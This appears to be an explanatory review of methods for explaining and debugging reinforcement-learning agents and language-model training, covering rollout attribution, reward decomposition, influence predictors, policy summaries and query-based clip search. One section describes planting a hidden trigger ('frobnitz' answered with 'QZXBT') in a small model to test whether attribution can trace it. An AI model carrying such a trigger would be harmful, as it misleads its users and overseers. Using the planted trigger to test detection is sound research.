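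Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, filter the individual answers that language models give to mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning problems. They score each answer by comparing its gradient with that of a set of solutions that people prefer, then remove answers with negative scores and give more weight to those with high ones. The method significantly outperformed the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. On school mathematics problems, for example, the smallest model answered 46% correctly, compared with 40% under ordinary PPO. The tests may overstate the significance of these results, because they appear to rest on five test runs of each trained model, which would not capture differences between training runs.

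Among answers that reached the right result, those with negative scores more often contained faulty logic, nonsense or skipped steps. This helps engineers because a reward based only on correct results would miss these faults. But the score measures similarity to how people write solutions, so it may partly reflect style. It could be low for a correct solution in an unusual form or high for a fluent one with a hidden error.

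In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution finds real causes by planting a behaviour whose cause was known. He taught a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He first showed it a few direct examples, then gave it a bonus for some of the answers that contained "QZXBT", but only early in training. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect.

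The gradient methods identified the steps in which the model was learning something, but not which answers taught it this behaviour, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient. Of the answers they ranked highest, 38% to 42% had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance. Ranking by gradient size alone, with no reference to "QZXBT", did about equally well. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. The bonus made the rewards differ, which produced larger gradients.

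A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' approach looked only at recent answers. It found none of the right ones, because the bonus had ended long before. An engineer who notices a behaviour late in training therefore can't trace it by examining only the latest round.

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each answer in a new set. He measured how often an answer containing "QZXBT" ranked above one without it, after correcting for the probability the model assigned to each answer. Guessing would give 50%. Three training runs with the same settings gave 49%, 62% and 63%, and resampling answers from the second model lowered its result from 62% to 53%. The same method could therefore seem to work or fail depending on which answers the researcher sampled.

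The gradient of "QZXBT" itself was more consistent, aligning in all three runs with a target built from places where the word appeared in the model's own answers. In a long answer, the gradients of the other words can obscure this signal, so it may be better to attribute behaviour to particular words than to whole answers. Nautiyal tested only one artificial word in one small model, and a habit such as flattery can't be traced to a single word.

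## Answering "why not?" from the agent's experience of rewards

Engineers can use influential records to find faults in training, but a user who watches the robot take the long way round just wants to know why it didn't go up. Alabdulkarim and colleagues designed Experiential Explanations to answer such questions. During training, extra models learn how strongly each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs, affects each state. The system later uses these models, rather than individual records, to compare the robot's route with the one the user expected, and produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

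### Splitting an action value into its parts

An older technique, reward decomposition, keeps the rewards apart from the start. The designer sorts them into types, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type c. The ordinary action value is the sum of these parts:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

For the robot in front of the wall, the parts are:

| First move | Goal | Stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
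| Up | 7.29 | −3.42 | 3.87 |
| Down | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |

The upper route gains 1.39 by being shorter but loses 3.42 beside the stairs. The ten-move detour with the same total would have that entire total in the goal column, so the user could tell the two cases apart. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the technique to show when the agent expects each reward. On the upper route, that would be a penalty of 2 on each of the second and third moves and a reward of 10 on the fourth.

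The parts show what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play a small strategy game with six types of reward and a separate network for each. The values for damaging friendly forts were very negative even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent attacked its own side only when it had no alternative. This happened because the training algorithm included the agent's random exploratory moves in its value estimates. The agent had sometimes hit its friends by accident while exploring, and its values still included the risk of such accidents after exploration had stopped, which the total for each action would not have revealed.

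Reward decomposition requires the designer to build the agent around the separate values. Alabdulkarim and colleagues wanted to explain agents without changing them, so they put the separate values in models outside the agent.

### One extra model for each source of reward

Alabdulkarim and colleagues call these models influence predictors. Each one is a neural network that learns from the agent's own experience but counts only one source of reward:

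U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c on this step, or 0 if the reward came from another source. The rule is the same as in Q-learning, except that it uses the absolute value of the reward, so a penalty also becomes a positive measure of strength.

After each episode, the program copies the agent's training records once for each source. In the copy for the stairs, it keeps the size of any penalty from the stairs and sets all other rewards to 0. The stairs predictor trains on these copies. The predictors never choose an action, so the agent learns just as it would without them.

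The researchers first tested this in MiniGrid, a simple grid game where stepping into a dangerous object ends the run with a penalty of 1. They set γ to 0.5 for the predictors. If the stairs worked the same way, their influence would be 1 when the robot is one step away, because its next move could land on them. It would be 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at three.

The "max" always selects the action with the most influence, which here is the move towards the stairs. The number therefore measures how readily the robot could reach the stairs, not how likely it is to do so. A robot that always walks past the stairs and one that often falls down them would both have an influence of 1 at the square next to the stairs. With reward decomposition, the stairs part would be 0 for the first robot and negative for the second.

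The predictors also discount future rewards more heavily than the agent, which used a discount factor of 0.99. A reward ten moves away keeps 91% of its value for the agent, but only 0.2% for the predictors. A distant reward can therefore determine the agent's action while barely affecting the predictors' outputs at that point.

### Simulating the route the user expected

When the user proposes a different action, the system runs a simulator twice from the current state. In one run, the agent acts as usual. In the other, the system makes the agent take the user's action and then lets it carry on. The user can also specify a longer sequence of actions, which is useful because a robot forced to take only one step up might then turn round and go down.

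The system then looks up each predictor's highest value in every state and averages these values over each route. Suppose the robot passes through four states on the upper route, at 3, 2, 1 and 2 steps from the stairs. The average influence of the stairs is (0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.56. On the lower route it passes through six states, at 3 to 8 steps from the stairs. If the goal is worth 1 and lies four moves away by the upper route and six by the lower one, the averages are:

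| | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the stairs | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Influence of the goal | 0.47 | 0.33 |

To turn this into a sentence, the system fills in a template with a short text that the designer supplies for each reward, such as "fall down stairs". It leaves out any reward that has a similar influence on both routes. Here the explanation would certainly mention the stairs, but it would add that the upper route is better for reaching the goal only if the designer considers a difference of that size worth mentioning.

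An average can hide a danger on a long route. If the upper route had four more squares, all far from the stairs, its average would fall from 0.56 to about 0.28, even though the robot would pass just as close to the stairs.

With a simulator, one could also add up the rewards of each type along both routes without using the predictors. Saulières lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative, and five of them use the rewards obtained. In the original staircase example, this sum would show a penalty of 4 on the upper route. The predictors add information only when a route passes near a hazard without touching it, because the simulated penalty is then zero.

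But in that case, the hazard may not be the reason for the agent's choice. If walking past the stairs carries no penalty, a robot has a reason to avoid them only if it might fall, for example because it still acts partly at random. If a robot that never missteps went down for some unrelated reason, its user could still read that going down "feels safer".

### Fifteen rewards at once

In the published version of the paper, Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tried the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials and makes tools until it can dig up a diamond. It receives rewards for steps towards the diamond and penalties for making weapons or killing creatures. Fifteen predictors cover these rewards and changes in the agent's health.

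A summary of 15 influences over a whole run would be hard to read, so these explanations cover only the action in question and the five steps after it. The system finds the predictor with the highest value in each state and collects these predictors for each path. If both paths have the same set, it instead lists the three influences with the highest averages on each path.

In one example, an agent named Jade collects wood from a sparse forest rather than a dense one. The user reads that this choice led Jade to prioritise building a table, making a stone pickaxe and getting stones. In the dense forest, Jade would have had to think about owning a wooden pickaxe, fear for its health and avoid dangerous zombies.

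The predictors' values rise as the agent approaches a reward and drop once the agent obtains it, so the list roughly follows the agent's next few subgoals. This gives a user a short forecast of the agent's behaviour, which a single action value can't provide.

However, the ranking doesn't show how much each reward matters. The diamond is worth 50 and the other achievements between −1 and 1, so the researchers put all the predictors on a common scale before comparing them. Otherwise the diamond would probably dominate most lists. After rescaling, a small reward that is unusually close can rank above the diamond, even if the diamond is the main reason for the action.

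Influence also has a different meaning in Crafter. The predictors there learn with proximal policy optimization, which estimates the average reward the agent receives when it follows its own policy. Their values should therefore reflect what the agent tends to do, whereas the MiniGrid predictors show what it could do. A user who reads both kinds of explanation has no way to know about this difference.

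### Do the predictors agree with the agent?

The predictors are separate from the agent, so their explanations of it can be wrong. To measure fidelity in MiniGrid, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted each action's total negative influence from its total positive influence and checked whether the agent took the action with the highest result. It did in 72% of cases. A classifier they trained to predict the agent's action from the influences was right 76% of the time.

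Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1, and to over 90% at higher thresholds. The researchers conclude that fidelity is very high when decisions matter most. But with γ at 0.5, an influence above 0.1 only means that a goal or hazard is within about four moves. The choice between two routes often comes earlier, and may matter more than the last few steps to the goal. States with an influence above 0.1 made up at least 20% of the environment, and if all states count equally, agreement in the others was at most about 69%.

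In Crafter, the predictors' combined estimates of how good each state was differed from the agent's by only 3.13% on average, over nine test runs with different starting positions. Much of this match is expected, because the agent's total reward is the sum of its parts and both sets of estimates come from the same training runs with the same discount factor of 0.95. If the networks learn well, their estimates should add up to the agent's. The low error is good evidence that they learned well, but it doesn't show that the explanations select the reward that decided an action.

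Agreement on actions in Crafter was 73%. Neighbouring moves often have similar values, so a small error in the values can change the preferred action. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward one step further away is worth 5% less, so a 3% error in each of two estimates could reverse their order.

The predictors are probably least reliable on the route the user proposes. They learn only from states that the agent visits, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that the predictors make more errors in states it rarely visits. A "why not" question asks about a route that the agent has learned to avoid, so the agent may have little experience of it after the early stages of training.

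### Two tests with people

In the MiniGrid study, 81 people watched an agent head for a green square in a room with coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. Each person predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down. The first prediction was always wrong, because the researchers chose which shape was dangerous only after the person had answered. They then kept that shape dangerous so people could learn from their mistake. After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

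One group read experiential explanations. Another saw a heatmap with the agent's estimated value for every square, and a third saw the average action values along the two routes. The Crafter study, with 96 people, had no heatmap group. The table shows how many people got both later MiniGrid predictions right, and how many got the Crafter prediction right after the explanation:

| Explanation | MiniGrid | Crafter |
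|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (85.7%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |
| Heatmap | 12 of 19 (63.2%) | – |
| Agent's values | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 9 of 32 (28.1%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55.0%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) |

In MiniGrid, experiential explanations did significantly better than no explanation. Their lead over heatmaps and action values was not statistically significant, and the lead over action values was only four people.

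The experiential explanations also had an advantage that doesn't depend on influence predictors. They named the dangerous shape, as in "the dangerous blue obstacles", which was what participants had to find out. Participants who saw heatmaps or action values had to work it out themselves. A group that only read "the agent avoids blue squares" might have done just as well. The study would have needed such a group to show that comparing routes helps.

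People rated the experiential explanations highest on average for every quality except trust. They found these explanations significantly easier to understand (4.38 out of 5) than action values (3.28) or heatmaps (3.00). An explanation that mentions a hazard gives people a reason to be careful, so the lower trust rating isn't necessarily a fault.

For the Crafter study, the researchers changed the game's pictures, turning trees into rocks and zombies into ducks, so that people couldn't rely on knowledge of Minecraft. Each person guessed one of the agent's decisions, received an explanation or none, and then predicted a later decision. In the experiential group, the share who answered correctly rose from 41% before the explanation to 72% after it. The other groups hardly changed.

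This result is clearer than the one from MiniGrid, but the test favoured the experiential explanations. The correct answer was the option connected with the most influential reward, and the explanation listed the agent's main influences, so people were partly applying a forecast they had just read. Alabdulkarim and colleagues reply that the explanations didn't simply give the answers away, since only 43% of the group's written reasons relied on the explanation alone.

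Even some participants who predicted well wanted more explanation. One said the descriptions explained what Jade was doing, "but not necessarily why". Another answered every question correctly but said Jade's motivation made no sense without knowing the goal. The explanations list the next few rewards but don't show how they lead to the diamond.

### Where the method can be used

The method needs rewards that a designer can separate and name. An agent that learns chess only from wins and losses has a single source of reward, so comparing influences could show only that one move is better for winning. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of the separation by giving a language model the code of a reward function and prompting it to return the same function divided into named components. This works if the reward is already a sum of understandable terms, but not if it comes from another neural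 network that outputs a single score.

The system also needs a simulator accurate enough to predict what would follow from the user's action. If the simulated robot can pass through a gap that the real one can't, the user gets an explanation of an impossible route. The need for an accurate simulator is one reason such methods remain largely confined to games. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* described counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning as limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

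The predictors train alongside the agent, so an engineer can't add them to a finished agent whose training records are gone. They also don't show whether a penalty caused the decision. Irfan and colleagues tested this by removing logged penalties and replaying the training.

The wording of the explanations can suggest more than the models contain. "Fear" and "feels safer" come from templates, and the number behind them may only mean that a hazard is nearby. The phrase about avoiding dangerous zombies is a more serious example. The zombie predictor tracks a penalty for killing zombies, while a separate predictor tracks the agent's health. If the phrase comes from the zombie predictor, a user would think Jade avoids zombies because they might hurt it, when the reward discourages Jade from killing them.

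Participants readily made up motives. Several thought Jade wanted a pet lizard or crab, and one described the grey ducks as "evil robot ducks". All the groups saw the name Jade, and people who got no experiential explanations also made up motives, so the templates can't be the only cause. But people this ready to imagine motives may well take "fear" literally. A plainer sentence, such as "the upper route passes one step from the stairs, and falling reduces the reward by 1", would give the same information without suggesting a feeling.

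### Showing the world the agent expected

A user who can't retrain the robot may still be able to change its surroundings, for example by putting a gate across the stairs. Several of the same researchers later looked for explanations that show what to change. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. This model can also simulate the user's proposed route, so the system needs no separate simulator.

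A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, takes a state and the action that led to it and predicts the state that came before. When the user names the action they wanted, the network generates a picture of the world in which the agent would normally have taken that action. The user can then look for differences between the picture and the real scene.

In a study with 70 people, agents failed to make coffee because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. People who saw the generated pictures identified the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who saw only the agent's behaviour. The researchers had trained each agent in one unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The expected world was therefore always close to that layout, and a photograph of the original kitchen might have helped people just as much.

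The network can only generate situations similar to those it trained on, so if the robot never met a gate in training, the picture won't show one. Singh and colleagues also don't report testing the explanation directly by putting the agent in the generated state and checking that it takes the user's action.

### Key memories and chances of success

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, also save information during training, but they save particular states. Their agent combines a deep network with a small memory, which stores states that the network is bad at evaluating. The agent's estimate of a state is a weighted average:

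V = β V_memory + (1 − β) V_network

The weight β is larger when the current state is close to a stored one. After training, the agent does a test run, and the method lists the memories the agent used and the action it took each time. The list includes only memories with β above 0.5, which contributed more to the estimate than the network did. On a grid with penalty squares, the result is a short list of positions and moves.

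Blakeman and Mareschal tested the lists on new agents, not on people. New agents given a list from the best fully trained agent solved two grid worlds in about 250 episodes, while the original agents had trained for 1,000. Lists from earlier in training also helped new agents learn quickly but usually left them with lower final scores. In the task where a car has to rock out of a valley, randomly chosen memories worked much worse than the selected list. The lists contain useful instructions, but they don't answer "why not?" For the robot, a list might include "at the wall, go down", with no mention of the stairs.

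Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, answer "why not?" with probabilities of success. In one example, a robot arm that sorts objects explains that it picked up an object because this gave it a 59% chance of finishing the task, compared with 38% for moving left. The researchers propose three ways to get such numbers:

- **Counting:** the share of the times the agent took an action that belonged to successful runs.
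- **Learning:** a second table, updated like the action values, which records success instead of reward. It uses the action the agent really takes next, so it reflects the agent's own behaviour and not the easiest way to reach a reward.
- **Conversion:** a formula that turns an action value directly into a probability, with no extra memory.

The conversion formula is

P = ½ log₁₀( Q(s,a) / R ) + 1

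where R is the total reward for completing the task, and results below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1. On a navigation task with six rooms, the converted values were close to the counted ones, with a mean squared error below 0.01. The figures of 59% and 38% also come from the formula, but in the sorting task the researchers had no counted probabilities to compare them with.

The formula converts a low action value into a low probability of success, but a value can also be low because the route is long or unpleasant. For the robot at the wall, R is 10, so going down gets a probability of 89% and going up gets 79%, even though both routes always reach the goal. The ten-move detour would also get 79%, so the formula, like the action value, doesn't distinguish it from going up.

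Percentages are easier to understand than action values, which makes such errors more likely to mislead. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, that 228 people rated explanations with probabilities higher than those with action values. A person who reads "79%" would expect the robot to fail about one in five attempts on the upper route, although it would arrive every time.

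## What people can predict and which faults they find

People can misread examples as easily as percentages. A set of clips shows what an agent did in a few states, and viewers must infer what it would do in others. Several experiments have measured how well people predict this, and a few have tested whether examples help them find faults.

### Copying an example or inferring a goal

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose examples for two imagined readers. One uses imitation learning, looking for the most similar example and expecting the agent to do the same again. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the agent's rewards from the examples and then planning how to collect them.

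For a reader who infers rewards, every example narrows down what they could be. If an optimal agent takes action a in state s when it could have taken a′, then

w · [ μ(s,a) − μ(s,a′) ] ≥ 0

where w lists the reward for each feature of the world, and μ(s,a) lists how much of each feature the agent meets after taking a, with later encounters discounted. Suppose a reader knows that the robot's goal is worth 10 but not how large the penalty p is for each square beside the stairs. When the robot takes the lower route, the reader learns that 5.90 is at least 7.29 − 1.71p, so p is at least 0.81. Suppose the robot then goes up from another starting point, where the upper route is the same but the lower one takes twelve moves and is worth only 3.14. This means that p is at most 2.43. Two runs have narrowed the penalty to a range around its true value of 2, and a third run by the lower route from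 the first starting point would have added nothing. Lage and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for the fewest runs that together give all the available limits.

The program simulates a reader who predicts the agent's actions by copying them from examples of similar states. It links similar states and spreads the examples' actions along the links, so that closer examples count for more. It adds one example at a time, always picking the one that leaves the simulated reader with the fewest wrong predictions.

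If someone moved the stairs, a reader who had inferred the penalty could predict the robot's new route, while a reader who only copied its past actions would expect the old one. But inferring rewards requires knowing what each action leads to, which is much easier on a grid than when treating a disease.

### Summaries for the wrong reader

Lage and colleagues tested both summaries on 147 people. One task was a gridworld whose coloured tiles carried different rewards. In the other, an agent used six blood measurements to decide which of two HIV drugs to give, if any. Each person saw one summary for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the two simulated readers on the same states:

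| Task | Reader the summary was meant for | Simulated copier | Simulated goal-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copier | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Goal-inferrer | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Gridworld | Copier | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Gridworld | Goal-inferrer | 11% | 100% | 37% |

A simulated reader given the wrong summary did little better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the gridworld. The researchers picked summaries and test states that produced this contrast, so it is partly a result of the study's design.

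In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. People answered about one more question in nine correctly with the summary designed for copying, a significant difference. That summary showed twelve separate states, whereas the other showed four runs of three consecutive states, and the states within each run were probably similar. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing more varied cases. The study could have measured how much by showing another group twelve random states.

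In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no difference, but people's reasoning apparently did. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, and the 11 who described copying were right 27% of the time. This doesn't prove that the strategy caused the accuracy, because more attentive people may have been more likely both to look for a goal and to predict well. Some people inferred the wrong goal, thinking the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to the colour of the tiles. A few runs that pass through the centre can fit both ideas, so only a run that fits just one of them can correct the mistake.

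Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, also found that people who reasoned from behaviour to rewards made the best predictions. Her study used a lesson instead of a single summary. People watched a robot's correct runs and took short tests on new layouts. Some also had to correct runs that the robot would never make. Correcting these runs and explaining their reasoning aloud seemed to help people remember the policy longer.

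The demonstrations in these lessons come from a program that keeps many guesses about what the learner thinks the rewards are. After the robot's first run, guesses that put the stairs penalty below 0.81 would lose weight. If the learner predicted the wrong route in a test, the program would shift weight towards guesses that explain the error and could choose the next run to correct it. Everyone in Narayan's study saw the same prepared sequence, so the study did not test whether fitting each lesson to its learner helps.

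### Better clips or heat maps?

A viewer might generalise better if the clips also marked what the agent was responding to. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested this with saliency maps that highlighted in green the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's choice. They made the maps by dividing the network's value for the chosen action among the units in each earlier layer, back to the pixels.

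In one study, researchers trained three deep Q-networks to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One played for the normal score, another earned rewards only for power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched five clips of each agent. One group saw random clips, and the other saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected for variety and a large gap in action values. Half of each group saw the clips with green highlights. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

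| Clips | Better player chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random with highlights | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected | 70% | 2.50 |
| Selected with highlights | 71% | 2.55 |

The object score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Selecting the clips significantly improved this score, with or without highlights. Selection also helped people choose the better player, though the effect was significant only without highlights. Highlights did not significantly improve performance in either task. They may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in their own words (an average score of 2.13 against 1.50), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

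Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave mentioned the highlights. In pilot tests, some people thought that an agent with widely spread highlights was good because it considered more information, but it had not yet learned what to look at. The highlights also changed little between some actions, so they couldn't show why the agent had preferred one action to another. An engineer who knows these limits can still use the highlights to check whether a network responds to the right part of the screen.

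Random clips are a poor way to learn about rare events. Each clip in this study covered 21 states, so a summary of five clips covered 105. An event that occurs once in every 1,000 states would appear in about one summary in ten. Selecting clips by action values can also miss the event if a faulty agent underestimates how much its choice matters there.

### Examples that persuade

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested whether examples help users recognize when a system's advice is wrong. Their system was a fictional adviser on insulin doses for people with diabetes. It used fixed rules, not reinforcement learning, but the explanations resemble those that a user of a trained agent might see.

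One group read rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another read two past cases, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A third got no explanation. In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it.

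Neither kind of explanation significantly improved participants' predictions. The rules helped people name the deciding factor, but people could read that factor directly in the rules, much as participants in the MiniGrid study could read the name of the dangerous shape in the explanations. People who saw examples did no better at predicting or at naming the factor than people who saw no explanation. Several participants found it hard to apply what they had read to new situations. More practice might have helped the example group in particular, since finding a threshold from pairs of cases takes time.

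Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007). The group with rules felt they understood the system better, but their predictions were no better.

In the second experiment, another 45 people chose doses with the help of a system that was wrong a third of the time. During practice, they learned after each choice whether it was correct. People who saw either examples or rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, including when the advice was wrong. The effect was stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049). Neither group made significantly more correct decisions than the group without explanations. With about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, and the example group had the highest accuracy.

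The examples may have been persuasive because the advice was correct in both past cases. They gave people a reason to trust the system but no information about where it fails. A pair that included a similar case with wrong advice might be more useful, but van der Waa and colleagues didn't test one.

### Written summaries and video

Ratings also did not match accuracy in *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), which replaces clips with a written summary. The method records 50 runs, turns each observation and action into a sentence, and prompts a language model to describe the patterns. To avoid an unusual result, it generates ten summaries and keeps the fifth closest to their average meaning.

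Six people with experience of training agents checked the summaries. On average, the summaries covered 81% of the points these people had made themselves after watching the agents, and the people accepted 82% of the points in the summaries, with half credit for partial matches. All six rejected the claim that an agent often checked for walls next to it.

In the main study, 192 people saw agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. They watched two minutes of an agent's play, then compared its written summary with a HIGHLIGHTS video. The text got higher ratings on every question, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent. Each participant then received only one type of summary and had to match each summary to one of three short clips. Accuracy was similar for the two types, with no significant difference for any of the three agents. For one agent, people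 who had the text were significantly more confident.

The preference may partly reflect the order of the tasks. Everyone had just watched two minutes of video, so the text gave them something new, while the HIGHLIGHTS clips were just more video.

Several people liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. But the language model had received only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so its reasons were guesses. One participant believed they had learned the agent's "strategies and code" from the text, including a rule to turn right at walls. The agent was a neural network that contained no such rule, even if it often behaved as though it did. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each written claim, which would let readers check whether the agent behaves as described, but not why.

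### Putting two agents side by side

Two good agents are hard to compare from separate summaries because both may do the right thing in the states they rate as important. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) instead shows the moments where the agents disagree. One agent plays while the program checks which action the other would take in each state. When the actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent continue. Later the agents swap roles, because the one in control determines which states they reach.

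The agents disagree far too often to show everything. Many disagreements are also trivial, such as passing a car on the left or the right and ending up in the same place. The method therefore ranks each one by comparing the states that the two agents have reached after h steps:

importance = | V(s₁) − V(s₂) |

V is the sum of both agents' values for a state, with each agent's values scaled to between 0 and 1. If the agents give the first end state 0.9 and 0.8 and the second 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. But if each gives 0.9 to its own end state and 0.3 to the other's, both sums are 1.2 and the importance is 0. The formula therefore selects disagreements in which both agents' values favour the same outcome. This helps when one agent is better, but it can hide differences between agents with different goals.

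In one experiment, 74 people compared three Frogger players with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For every pair of players, people who saw disagreements between the two picked the better one significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS videos. Some viewers thought the best player was indecisive because a single HIGHLIGHTS clip showed it hopping between logs.

In the second experiment, 45 people compared driving agents trained with different rewards and judged which agent gave more priority to, for example, keeping its distance. The disagreement clips did significantly better in only one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent all happened to show it in the bottom lane, which the other agent was rewarded for using. The disagreement clips also misled people, because some showed an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made keeping its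 distance look like a low priority. Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction, so people didn't notice when their summary was the better one.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, applied the idea to an agent before and after an update. People corrected an agent's moves on a grid with coloured balls and lava, and the program replaced the agent's policy with the available one that best matched their corrections. The new policy was sometimes worse, but people tended to assume their feedback had helped, even though the instructions warned that it might not. Showing both versions on the board where their scores differed most made people significantly better at telling whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse.

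The board with the largest difference isn't always representative. Suppose an update gains half a point on 17 boards and loses 6 points on an eighteenth. The update is better on average, but the user would see only the board where it does worse. A cautious user might want to see that board anyway, but would need to know how unusual it is.

### Asking for the right clip

All of these methods decide what to show before the user has asked anything. With Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, users describe the behaviour they want to see by choosing a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition on what happens between them. For example, an engineer can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and stays behind one until it reaches lane 4. The program translates the menu choices into a formula:

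(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane 4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step", and U means "until". The program scans forward through recorded play to the end of a matching stretch, then backwards to find the start. In a first study, 40 people with no training in logic matched queries to clips or descriptions. They did better than chance on all six questions and were right about 90% of the time on four of them.

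In the second study, thirteen graduate students debugged a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. They first watched two clips of the fault and proposed a cause. Eight students then tested their ideas with queries, while five used a fixed list of 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. Answers scored 3 points for the exact trigger and 1 for part of it. A first answer could also score 2 if it listed the exact trigger among other possibilities.

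| | Queries | Fixed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of first ideas | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average score of final answers | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Students who ended with the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing ideas | 30 | 47 |

Students with queries did better, 4 in 8 against 1 in 5, but this is weak evidence that queries help. The difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.56 by Fisher's exact test), and the students with queries had more room to improve.

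Four of the five students with fixed clips had included the right trigger among their first ideas, but three of them abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't ask for the clips that would have settled the question. One student said that even 100 more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because "I need to refute". HIGHLIGHTS also tended to pick moments just before a crash, so a clip might have begun after the event that triggered the fault.

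After seeing the two clips, a student who could make queries suspected that the fault needed both lane 2 and a car below. The student asked for clips with both conditions and saw the car lose control. Removing the lane condition still returned mostly clips from lane 2, so the student specified other lanes, then tested lane 2 on its own, and found that only the combination produced the fault.

Queries didn't help people who asked the wrong questions. One student had identified no part of the trigger at the start, and still hadn't after submitting three queries and watching 20 clips. Two others confirmed an idea but finished with an answer that was only partly right. This mistake is easy to make because someone who suspects that lane 2 alone is the trigger and asks for clips from lane 2 will see some crashes. The suspicion will look correct until they ask for clips from lane 2 with no car below.

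The menus also limit what an engineer can find. The highway version allows about 30,000 queries, but participants in the first study asked for control over the car's speed, which it didn't offer. One student in the debugging task began with a theory about speed and needed nine queries and 72 clips to reach the right answer. If speed had been the trigger, the student would have had no direct way to test it with the menus. The program searches only recorded play, so an empty result may mean either that the agent never behaves that way or that the situation never came up.

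The task was easier than ordinary debugging in one respect, because the students knew that the car had a fault and had seen it happen. An engineer with a new agent may not know that it has a fault. Fixed summaries could help by showing behaviour that nobody thought to ask about, and the engineer could then use queries to test what caused it.
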